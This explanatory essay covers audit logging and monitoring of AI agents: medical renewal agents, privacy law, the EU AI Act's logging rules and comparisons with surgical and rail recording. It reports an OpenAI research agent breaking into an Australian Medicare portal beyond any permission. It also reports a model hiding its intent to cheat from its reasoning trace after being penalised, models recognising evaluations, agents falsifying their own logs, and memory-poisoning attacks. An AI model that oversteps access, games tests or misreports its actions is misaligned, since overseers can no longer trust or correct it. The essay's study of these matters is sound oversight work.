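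The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether recording made surgery safer. A recorder also misses harm that develops after the patient leaves the theatre, and earlier mistakes, such as a decision to operate on someone who didn't need surgery.

Staff worry about how other people might use the recordings. *Exploring stakeholder perceptions around implementation of the Operating Room Black Box for patient safety research* (2019), by Cole Etherington and colleagues, reports interviews with people at a Canadian hospital that was planning to install the system. Their concerns included privacy and the risk of lawsuits. A hospital that wants surgeons to learn from their mistakes has good reason to keep the recordings away from managers who handle discipline, much as airlines do with cockpit audio.

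In South Korea, surgical video instead serves as evidence in investigations and disputes. In 2016, a student named Kwon Dae-hee bled heavily during jaw surgery in Seoul and later died. His mother obtained the clinic's video and used it to show that the surgeon had left during the operation. Since September 2023, Korean hospitals have had to install cameras in theatres where patients are unconscious, and to film if the patient or a guardian asks, with some exceptions. Hospitals must keep the video for at least 30 days. Investigators, courts and the official body that mediates medical disputes can obtain it. Otherwise, it can be released only if the patient and all the staff in the recording agree.

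The Korean law gives patients evidence they could hardly get any other way, since they were unconscious at the time. It also gives surgeons more reason to fear the camera than the Toronto system does. The same video could be used both as evidence and to review mistakes, but staff would probably be less frank about their mistakes if a court could later use the recording.

US law protects some safety analysis from use in lawsuits. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can keep certain material it prepares for a patient safety programme confidential. The protection doesn't cover the original medical record. This could complicate the handling of an AI agent's log, which may be both part of the medical record and raw material for a safety review.

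### One renewal and three kinds of data

Suppose the agent handles the lisinopril request correctly this time. Under Doctronic's protocol, the software must pass a case to a doctor when the prescription database shows a different dose. The doctor sees that the cardiologist cut the dose to 5 mg and renews the prescription at that dose.

| Step | Clinical record | Device performance data | Personal data about a clinician |
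|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the pill bottle | Drug and dose on the label | Whether the software read the label correctly | Name of the original prescriber |
| Database query | Current prescription for 5 mg | Time taken and any errors | Names of other prescribers |
| Screening questions | Side effects, allergies and illnesses | Questions the software skipped or misunderstood | Usually none |
| Referral to a doctor | Reason for the referral | Versions of the model and guidelines; result of each check | Name of the doctor who received the case |
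| Doctor's decision | Renewal at 5 mg | Whether the doctor agreed with the software | Time the doctor took and any decision to overrule the software |
| Order to the pharmacy | Drug, dose and quantity | Whether the order arrived | Names of the prescriber of record and the pharmacist |

A patient's next doctor needs the clinical record but has little use for response times, while an engineer needs the device data but rarely the patient's name. Data about clinicians are the hardest to separate because they are often the same facts as the clinical and device data. For example, the entry "Dr Lee changed 10 mg to 5 mg after 40 seconds" describes the patient's treatment, the software's performance and how fast Dr Lee works.

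The log should record the named prescriber and the actual reviewer in separate fields, and leave the reviewer field empty if nobody reviewed the order. Under the Doctronic agreement, a doctor can be the named prescriber without ever interacting with the patient, and Utah has agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against a doctor for taking that role. HealthDay reports that Nolla's acne prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. A log with only one field for the doctor could make it look as if that person had made the decision.

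### Why the log collects more than the task needed

To renew a blood pressure drug safely, the agent has to check for interactions with the patient's other medicines, so the database may return prescriptions for depression or HIV. The agent uses these prescriptions for a few seconds, but if the log includes the whole reply, the company has them for as long as it keeps the log. Holland & Knight report that August AI's renewal software will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts, so even a request for a cholesterol drug could leave a record of the patient's mental health.

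A language model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the software usually sends it the whole conversation each time, which can add further copies of patient data to the log. If a medication history arrives after the second of ten calls, each of the remaining eight inputs may include it. A log that saves every input in full would then hold eight copies as well as the original reply. The language model that reviews Doctronic's patient interactions could create another copy.

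Patients also volunteer information. A patient asked about recent illness might mention a miscarriage or a brother's addiction. Nolla's app scans the patient's face, which is harder to disguise than a name.

HIPAA generally limits the use of patient data to the minimum necessary but makes an exception when a provider requests the data for treatment. The agent could therefore have good reason to fetch the full medication history, while an engineer who reads the log later should see only what the repair requires. Doctronic goes further in its proposal, promising that the software will process only the minimum necessary for a safe decision and store no more than is clinically necessary for "continuity of care and quality assurance". Quality assurance could justify keeping almost everything in a log, so the storage limit is weaker than it sounds.

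The agreement bans Doctronic from selling user data or using them for advertising or other commercial purposes, even with names removed. But the proposal describes using clinical outcomes to train the AI further, and it isn't clear whether improving a commercial product counts as a commercial purpose. The state should probably have settled this before the first patient signed up.

A log can hold less patient data if it stores a reference to each record and a digital fingerprint of the contents instead of a copy. If the database later overwrites a prescription, though, the reference no longer leads to the original. A fingerprint can also reveal the data. Lisinopril comes in only a few doses, so someone could compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the data before computing the fingerprint.

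Redaction removes names and other details that identify the patient. A reviewer checking whether the agent applied a guideline correctly can usually work without them. But an unusual drug, an age and a date may still identify a person in a small town. Redacting before the software saves the log can also destroy evidence. If the agent confused two patients called John Smith, a log without names and birth dates would hide the mistake. It is safer to keep the original log under restricted access and give most reviewers a redacted copy.

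Agent Flight Recorder gives each entry its own key, but a company could also divide the keys by reader. An engineer's key would open model versions and error messages, while the patient's medical history would need a second key that the company releases only for a stated reason. When the company no longer needs one patient's data, it can destroy that patient's key. The encrypted entries stay, so the hash chain still matches, but nobody can read them. This seems the most promising option because it restricts reading without deleting evidence early. It depends on who controls the keys, and a company that lost one by accident would lose the evidence too.

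Some data can be deleted sooner. Once the software has matched a driving licence to the patient, an investigator will rarely need the photograph, as long as the log shows how the check was done and whether it passed. Doctronic plans to store identity and medication photos in encrypted form. The medication photo is more useful to an investigator because it may be the only evidence of whether the software misread the label.

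Sending complete logs to a regulator creates a privacy risk. Utah's AI office is subject to the state's public records law, and its agreement with Doctronic warns that some records the office holds may become public. Redacted samples are therefore a sensible default for the monthly reports, even though they make it harder for the state to check Doctronic's work. State reviewers could read fuller records on the company's systems without taking copies.

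### The Medicare portal: recorded in June, reported in September

An incident in Australia shows that a record is of little use until somebody reads it and tells the people affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and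 settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. This is plausible for a statistics portal, but the company was reporting on its own agent. OpenAI offered to give the Australian government supporting evidence.

The delays came in several stages:

- **19 June to 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It found the activity in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
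- **12 August to 10 September:** OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- **10 to 11 September:** The email sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours, until the agency's security team found it in a daily check of the inbox.
- **11 to 15 September:** The team started to test the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

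The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI evidently had a usable record, since it could describe the agent's actions in some detail months later. More logging would not have shortened any of these delays. Shortening the first would have required earlier review, which is hard with billions of runs, though software could have prioritized agents that sent commands to government servers. The second was a delay in reporting a breach that OpenAI had already documented. The third might have been much shorter if OpenAI had phoned the agency's security staff.

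Under HIPAA, an organisation must tell affected patients about a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. OpenAI's 29 days would be within the 60-day limit if the count started on 12 August. But HIPAA also treats a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it through reasonable diligence. The law didn't apply to the Medicare case, but a similar test for AI agents would stop a company from postponing its reporting deadline by leaving its logs unread.

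## How monitoring a system differs from monitoring a person

When OpenAI searched billions of runs and found what its agent had done to the Medicare portal, nobody complained that the company had invaded the agent's privacy. Pilots and surgical staff have objected to being recorded at work, and train crews to cab cameras. This difference seems right for the agents in use today. But some objections to surveillance still apply when the subject is an agent, and all of them still apply to the people who appear in its log.

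### The reasons for privacy, applied to agents

Constant observation can be degrading even when it does the person no other harm. Few people would accept a camera in a staff changing room on the promise that only a computer would watch. This objection applies only to someone who can feel humiliated or lose the respect of others. Nobody has good evidence that current agents can, so an engineer who reads every word an agent wrote probably does it no wrong.

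Monitoring people at work can also record parts of their private lives that don't concern their employer. A recording of a train crew, for example, may include a conversation about a divorce. An agent has no life outside its tasks, so any private information in its log is about other people, such as the patients whose records it opened.

Freedom to deliberate is a harder case. People often need to try out a bad idea before they can reject it, and they do this less if someone may hold it against them later. Something similar can happen with models, though for a different reason. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its reasoning trace revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model often still cheated but kept its intention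 out of the trace. Developers who want informative traces may therefore have to limit how they use them in training, much as airlines limit their use of cockpit audio. This limit benefits the people who rely on the traces and is no reason to leave the traces unread.

Surveillance also adds to the power employers already have. Most employees can't refuse a camera without risking their pay, and the employer decides what to look for in the footage. An agent has no pay to lose, but an employer could use its logs to watch the staff. A hospital with no good reason to read its nurses' messages to each other could still read everything they type to a shared agent and claim it was only checking the software.

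Fear of punishment leads people to hide mistakes, so aviation law keeps safety investigators apart from the people who impose penalties. Engineers can retrain an agent or shut it down, and as far as anyone knows it doesn't fear either. But the engineers might well be afraid, and one who could lose her job over the log of a failed test has a reason to log less. Protection for honest reporting therefore still makes sense where AI agents are used, but it should cover the staff who build and run them.

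### Drug tests on the railways

American railways provide a strong argument for monitoring people in dangerous jobs with a method more intrusive than a camera. A 1979 study of seven large railroads estimated that one worker in eight had drunk on duty at least once during the year. Railroads banned drinking on duty and usually dismissed anyone they caught, but they relied on supervisors and colleagues to notice it and caught relatively few offenders. The Federal Railroad Administration counted at least 21 significant accidents from 1972 to 1983 in which alcohol or drugs were a probable cause or contributing factor. Those accidents killed 25 people.

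In 1985, the Federal Railroad Administration required railroads to take blood and urine samples from the crew after a serious accident, such as one that killed somebody or caused at least $500,000 of damage to railroad property. It also allowed breath or urine tests after certain violations, such as speeding or disobeying a signal. The railroad didn't need to suspect the employee of drinking or taking drugs in either case. Rail unions sued, and a federal appeals court held that railroads needed grounds to suspect a particular person. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by a vote of 7–2 in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989).

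The Court accepted that the tests were searches under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The amendment applied even though private railroads carried out the tests, because the government had required some tests and encouraged the rest. The Court then weighed the loss of privacy against the need for the tests.

It found that employees lost only limited privacy, because they worked in an industry that governments had long regulated for safety, including the health and fitness of its workers, and the rules didn't require anyone to watch them give a urine sample. It found the need for testing compelling, because an impaired employee can cause great loss of life before anyone notices a symptom, and the scene of a crash is too chaotic for investigators to work out whom to suspect. Alcohol also leaves the blood at a steady rate, so evidence disappears while someone applies for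 a warrant. Even a negative test would help by directing investigators towards faulty equipment or poor training.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by William Brennan, thought the majority had badly understated the intrusion. Under the agency's field manual, medical staff were to observe employees while they urinated. Urine could show drug use from up to 60 days earlier, long after any effect on the person's work, and could also reveal epilepsy, diabetes or depression. The rules didn't stop prosecutors from getting the results. Marshall agreed that there was no time to get a warrant before taking a sample, but argued that a railroad could get one before analysing it, because a stored sample doesn't spoil.

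Marshall's distinction between taking a sample and analysing it also applies to logs. A hospital has to record staff requests to an agent as they are made, or the evidence is lost. But it can still require anyone who wants to read the entries about a particular nurse to state a reason first.

Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but doubted the tests would deter drinking. Most people don't go to work expecting a major accident, he wrote, and if the risk of serious injury doesn't stop them from drinking, the risk of dismissal is unlikely to. He thought the need to find the causes of serious accidents was enough to justify the rules. His doubts are persuasive for tests given only after rare accidents, though random checks might deter people better. Finding causes is also the justification that applies most easily to AI agents, which have no job to lose.

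Marshall also pointed out that earlier decisions on regulatory searches had concerned an employer's property, not the workers' bodies. An agent is presumably more like property than like a worker's body, so even the dissenters might have accepted routine examination of its actions. *Skinner* supports constant recording of staff less strongly, because the Court approved tests only after events that the rules defined in advance, with little discretion over whom to test. A log of everything a nurse types to an agent covers every shift, whether or not anything goes wrong.

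### Necessity and notice in Europe

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it does little for people whose private employer decides on its own to monitor them. European law gives private-sector employees more protection.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007, it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript and dismissed him. The transcript included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them about his health and sex life. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. Among other things, they hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance that it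 might monitor him and read his messages.

Under the judgment, national courts should consider in such cases whether the employer gave clear notice beforehand, how much it monitored and for how long, and whether it read the messages or only noted that someone had sent them. The employer needs a legitimate reason to monitor, and a stronger one to read the content. Courts should also consider what happened to the employee as a result, what safeguards existed, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

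*Skinner* clearly differs on this last question. The rail unions had suggested training supervisors to recognise impaired colleagues instead of testing blood and urine, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to make the tests depend on whether a less intrusive method existed. In Europe, a hospital that wanted to find its agent's dosing errors would need to explain why it had to read entries containing nurses' names.

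The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties that apply before any dispute arises. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) discuss these duties for a program they built to find unapproved AI agents on employees' computers. An employer's legal basis for using such a program would usually be its legitimate interest in securing its systems, and it could collect only the data necessary for that purpose. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The employer would also have to inform employees, and should assume that it needs a formal assessment of the effects on their rights.

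Canale and Soulis's program scans each computer every hour and records which AI tools it finds. It checks the tools' configuration files but doesn't read the content of anyone's work with them. They acknowledge, though, that the hourly results form a timeline of when a person works with an agent. An employer looking only for software can therefore end up with a record of somebody's working day.

In France, according to Canale and Soulis, an employer must tell employees about a device before using it to collect personal information about them. A business with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult its works council, which represents the staff, before it introduces a way to monitor their activity. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. An employer would therefore have trouble justifying permanent review of the staff who use an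 agent, though this doesn't rule out a permanent log of the agent itself.

### Whether an agent's log is personal data

CPO Magazine's *Do AI Agents Have Rights?* defends monitoring agents against what its author considers excessive caution about privacy. The author had heard of a company that thought the GDPR prevented it from monitoring its developers' coding tools, including AI tools. The article argues that agents are not data subjects and have no reasonable expectation of privacy, so their prompts, tool calls and outputs are "operational telemetry, not personal data deserving protection".

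An agent's log can be personal data even though the agent isn't a data subject, a status EU law reserves for living people. The GDPR's definition of personal data covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether a person or a machine produced it. For example, a prompt relates to the nurse who typed it, and the agent's summary of a patient's illness relates to the patient. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, warns that action logs, records of how users interact with an agent, and even performance metrics may count as personal data.

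*Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), notes that logs will contain information about an agent's users and the people whose data it handles, and may also cover people whose data the organisation had no reason to process. The guidance also distinguishes a leak of recorded messages, which might never happen, from the recording of all someone's communications, which affects that person's rights from the start. Good security therefore only partly answers a complaint about the recording itself.

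*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) largely argues for collecting more information about agents, but it also warns that this could amount to collecting information about their users if agents take over much of what people now do for themselves. For example, if a woman asks an agent to find a divorce lawyer, compare flats and open a bank account in her own name, anyone who reads the agent's log could infer that her marriage is ending.

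Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because the company that runs an agent handles everything it does. Someone who wanted to follow the woman's plans could find everything in one place, instead of having to approach the lawyer, the letting agency and the bank separately. They warn that governments or companies could use this for unjustified surveillance, and conclude that governments and companies should limit the data they collect according to how risky the agent's activity is.

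Some proposals would make monitoring less intrusive. A company could check an agent's activity as it happens and block harmful actions without storing a log, much as a messaging service can filter a message without keeping the chat. Where logs exist, a reader might see only summary statistics or records without names. Access to identifiable records would require a compelling reason, approval from an independent third party, or both.

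Monitoring without storage would protect users well, but it would catch only problems that a person or program can recognise immediately. Investigators in the lisinopril case would have had nothing to examine, because nobody knew of the mistake until the patient fainted days later. This trade seems much more reasonable for an agent that books restaurants than for one that prescribes drugs, where it seems a poor choice.

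*Do AI Agents Have Rights?* is still right that if a company lets an agent into sensitive systems and then refuses to monitor it out of respect for privacy, the agent could expose far more private data than the monitoring would have. Privacy regulators appear to accept this. The UK's data protection regulator has suggested that organisations may need a separate system to read agents' logs and intervene, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026). The Spanish authoritySays logs help auditors trace what happened but can become intrusive monitoring if they are excessive, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

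### A nurse, a patient and a manager in one log

Suppose a hospital in the EU has an agent that arranges staffing and reschedules medicines at night. A nurse called Ana is alone on a ward with 14 patients, one of whom, Mr Novak, gets morphine every four hours. The log includes these entries:

| Time | Entry | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 23:40 | Ward manager refuses the agent's request for a second nurse | Manager |
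| 02:05 | Ana types: "On my own, 40 minutes behind. Move Mr Novak's 02:00 morphine to 03:00." | Nurse and patient |
| 02:05 | Agent reads Mr Novak's chart, which gives his diagnosis and a dose every four hours | Patient |
| 02:06 | Agent moves the 02:00 dose to 03:00 and leaves the next dose at 06:00 | Patient |

A colleague gives the 06:00 dose on schedule, only three hours after the last one, and Mr Novak becomes dangerously drowsy. The agent should have moved both doses or warned Ana about the short gap. An engineer can find this fault from the dose times and the rule that doses must be at least four hours apart, without seeing anyone's name.

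The other readers want different things from the log. Mr Novak wants to know why he got too much morphine too soon. The manager could use the 02:05 entry to discipline Ana for falling behind, and has a motive to keep quiet about the 23:40 entry. That earlier entry is Ana's best evidence in her own defence, and she would have lost it if the hospital had deleted all staff data to protect privacy.

Removing the names from the log wouldn't hide the nurse's identity. She was the only nurse on the ward, so anyone with the staff rota could identify her from the time of her prompts. The gaps between prompts might also show when she took breaks.

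In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. Ana's 02:05 prompt similarly relates to both her and Mr Novak, and they may disagree about who should see it.

In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his records. The same court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches. He could learn the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the court still had to take the employees' rights into account. By analogy, Mr Novak should be able to learn that the agent opened his chart at 02:05 to reschedule a dose, but he wouldn't automatically get Ana's name. The AEPD adds that a duly justified access request could cover the prompts users typed.

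The hospital can therefore review the agent's dose changes routinely and decide separately whether it has a reason to review Ana's conduct. Her manager shouldn't make that decision alone, since the log is also evidence about the manager. Ana should see the same entries as whoever judges her.

### Copying, pausing and testing an agent

The hospital can investigate its agent in ways it could never investigate Ana. It can pause the agent on every ward within minutes, save a copy of the software and its inputs, and run the 02:05 request a hundred times to see how often the mistake recurs. It can also remove the phrase "40 minutes behind" and run the request again to see whether the urgency made a difference. The hospital could not repeat the same night with Ana, because she would remember what happened the first time.

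Rerunning an agent does not always reproduce what it did. The AEPD notes that a small change, such as a delayed reply from another service, can lead an agent to take completely different steps. It attributes this to poor control over versions, memory and data sources rather than to agents as such. A hospital that records all of these should learn more from its reruns.

Because engineers can test copies of the system, they could look for dosing errors with thousands of invented patients and prompts before reading any real nurse's messages. If those tests would find the fault, it is harder for the hospital to argue that it needs to read logs that identify its staff. Some faults will still appear only in real use, because invented requests probably won't be as odd or hurried as real ones.

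Copies of an agent can also share a fault. If Ana forgets to move a second dose, that is little evidence that the nurse on the next ward will forget too, but if the agent forgets, every hospital with the same version may have the problem. Chan and colleagues point out that agents built on the same underlying model could share weaknesses even when different companies sell them.

Suppose 200 hospitals each use the same agent to move 50 doses a night, and it makes a particular mistake once in every 1,000 doses. Each hospital would see about one case every 20 nights, which could easily pass for a tired nurse's occasional lapse. Together, the hospitals would see ten cases a night. Reviewing an agent's log can therefore protect far more people than reviewing one worker's record, but somebody has to pool the hospitals' results.

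Investigators can also look further inside a model than inside a person. No recorder can store what Ana was thinking at 02:05, so they have to ask her, and she may have forgotten or be afraid to answer. An operator that runs its own model can record the calculations inside it as well as the reasoning trace. Researchers can interpret those calculations only in part, so the recording falls well short of a readable account of the decision. But collecting it doesn't violate anyone's privacy of thought, whereas a device that recorded a nurse's thoughts would be intolerable in almost any workplace.

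### Behaviour under observation

People often follow rules more carefully when they know someone is watching. They may also become self-conscious, or concentrate on whatever the observer measures, as truck drivers apparently did when electronic logs recorded their hours but not their speed.

Models can also behave differently under observation. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is. Logs from real use are a valuable check on this, but they can mislead too. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents made their own logs show something other than what had run.

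Agents are easier to check than people in one respect, because the law does not require operators to tell an agent that it is being monitored. European employers generally have to tell staff about monitoring, so they seldom see how people act when they believe nobody is watching. An operator can make an agent's tests resemble ordinary work as closely as possible, and compare its behaviour with and without signs that someone is watching. Users whose conversations are logged are still entitled to be told about the logging.

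### Whether an AI system could have an interest in privacy

Some philosophers and AI researchers think the interests of AI systems may eventually matter. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. A robustly agentic system is, roughly, one that can pursue goals through something like its own beliefs, desires and plans. The paper doesn't claim that any current system definitely has either property. It recommends that AI companies acknowledge the question, assess their systems for signs of both properties and prepare policies.

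Long, Sebo and Toni Sims apply this to safety work in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). They include surveillance among the safety measures that would raise ethical questions if people used them on humans or other animals, and they conclude that the tension is moderately strong. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in an August 2025 essay that there was no evidence of conscious AI, and urged companies not to build systems that appear conscious.

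Even if a system had interests that mattered morally, privacy might not be one of them. A mouse can suffer, but it does not seem to lose anything when a researcher films its cage. An AI system would have an interest in privacy only if observation distressed it or could damage something it had, such as relationships it wanted to keep private. Nobody has shown that current agents meet either condition. Logs might even help protect a system that could suffer, because they would be one of the few places its developer could look for signs of distress.

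## The duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act

Data protection law limits what Ana's hospital may do with its agent's log, but it doesn't generally require the hospital to keep one. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, could impose that duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026.

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and need an outside body's assessment before sale. Others are intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as evaluating employees or ranking emergency patients by urgency. A provider can argue that its Annex III system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI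 agent logging*, this argument is unlikely to succeed for an agent, which uses tools and responds to their results by itself.

### Who owes what

The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty | Owed to | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can record events automatically | No named recipient | The system's lifetime |
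| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | No named recipient | As long as the purpose warrants, and at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system; report risks and serious incidents | Provider and national authority | While it uses the system |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | No named recipient | As long as the purpose warrants, and at least six months |
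| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale | No named recipient; the plan goes into the technical documentation | The system's lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | Authority in the country where the incident happened | Within 15 days; sooner for the gravest cases |

Suppose a company sells a hospital an agent that ranks patients in the emergency department. The company must build in the recording and explain to the hospital how to collect and interpret the logs. The hospital must monitor the agent as the instructions describe. If staff find that it ranks chest pain too low in patients who speak through an interpreter, the hospital must stop using it and, without undue delay, tell the company and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. These duties appear in the European Commission's *Article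 26*, which also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

A patient's death caused by a wrong ranking is a serious incident. The hospital must immediately tell the company, and then the authority. The company must report to the authority as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than ten days after it or the hospital becomes aware of the death. The deadline is two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The company must tell the authority before altering the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

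OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting the Medicare incident would far exceed these deadlines. But the deadlines run from the day somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they would not cover the previous 54 days, when apparently nobody read the record. Articles 26(5) and 72 partly fill this gap by requiring the deployer and the provider to look for problems, but the Act doesn't specify how often.

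A company that fails to keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the July amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger companies.

### What Article 12 leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The log must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

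The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick a face out of a crowd. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for an agent that ranks emergency patients, and it doesn't require a particular log format for either kind of system.

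The logs' level of detail must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves much room for argument. In the lisinopril case, a company might say that the request, the model version and the final order were enough and that it didn't need to log the database's reply. The better reading is probably that an agent's log must include tool results, because without them nobody can reliably identify the situations in which the agent presents a risk, but a provider could still dispute this.

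Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence either. The Help Net Security article, whose author develops a tool for signing agents' logs, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. That is too strong, because investigators can often check a log against a pharmacy's or a database's own records. The article also predicts that any scheme with an outside signing key and chained entries will satisfy Article 12, but a correctly signed log can still leave out the tool results.

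A guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), lists integrity and authenticity among the principles for managing records, but it isn't binding. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work. That is a weak basis for requiring a hash chain, because the person with the most reason to edit a log may work for the company that owns the log.

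Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that the six-month minimum could run out before anyone recognises that an attacker has compromised an agent in small steps. For example, an attacker might plant harmless-looking notes in an agent's memory over several months, and the agent might act on them only after the company had deleted the earliest log entries. Articles 19 and 26 also do not expressly require companies to stop deleting logs after an accident, whereas US railroads must keep recorder data for a year after a reportable accident.

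Other laws can shorten or lengthen the retention period. Data protection law may require earlier deletion of some entries. In Germany, doctors must generally keep a patient's file for ten years after treatment ends, and part of an agent's log could belong in that file.

### Which sectors the Act reaches

The Act mostly leaves AI in aircraft, trains and road vehicles to the sector laws listed in Section B of Annex I. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in these products from all the logging, monitoring and incident duties in the table above. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, into account when it writes new rules for these sectors. The July amendments extended this duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation, and EASA's recording objectives already anticipate some of those requirements. The Commission's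 duty doesn't cover the six-month minimum for keeping logs or the reporting duties, but aviation and rail have their own rules on keeping recordings and investigating accidents.

The amendments also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, into Section B, with a stronger instruction to the Commission. It must write machinery rules that reflect the technical requirements and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will therefore have to keep the logs they control, but a factory that uses the robots may have no matching duty because the list omits Article 26.

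Medical devices remain in Section A, so the Act applies to them alongside EU device law. Under a new provision, Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements there. These limits can affect Article 12 and the provider's duty to keep logs, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. A manufacturer whose device injures a patient already reports the injury under device law, and the AI Act requires an additional report only for breaches of fundamental rights.

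The exemption for aircraft and trains doesn't cover software that evaluates employees' performance, which is high-risk under Annex III in any sector. A railway that used AI to grade drivers from cab footage would have to keep that software's logs for at least six months, although the Act would not directly require a log from an AI system that drove the train. A hospital would have the same duty if it used a language model to read its agent's log and rank doctors by how often they overrule the agent.

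### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (previously 2 August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (previously 2 August 2027). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments changing these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026. Many guides still give the August 2026 date, including one that Help Net Security published in April, before the amendments took effect.

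Pustozerova and colleagues read Article 73 as applying from 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed only part of the Act. The wording supports this reading, but the postponed part includes the test for what counts as high-risk, so it is unclear which providers, if any, would have to report an incident before December 2027.

If a provider sells the first copy of an Annex III agent before 2 December 2027, that copy and later copies of the same model are exempt from the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

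This rule works better for a device whose design stays the same for years than for an agent. A company may replace the language model inside its agent several times a year, and the Act doesn't specify whether that is a significant change of design. It probably should count as one, since a new model can change how the agent behaves on every task. But a company that wants to avoid the logging duties has a reason to describe each update as minor.

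### The two draft standards

Engineers will look for the missing detail in technical standards. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which deals only with AI system logging. Once the EU publishes a reference to the finished European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume that they meet the matching requirements of the Act.

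VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, describes both drafts. Under the European draft, providers use their risk management to identify which events to log. The draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in sensor values or performance, from changes in the system's users or surroundings.

The international draft specifies three triggers for logging:

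- **Operation:** the system's routine activity.
- **Automated monitoring:** checks on performance or safety.
- **Human oversight:** a user or operator intervenes.

The draft requires logs to include details of errors, including their severity and the state of the system at the time. Logs must also record which operation failed, any retries or fallback, whom the system notified and how it recovered. Entries also need times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The operator must decide who can read, write and delete entries, and should store long term only what the law requires. The draft includes a sample data structure but does not require a particular one.

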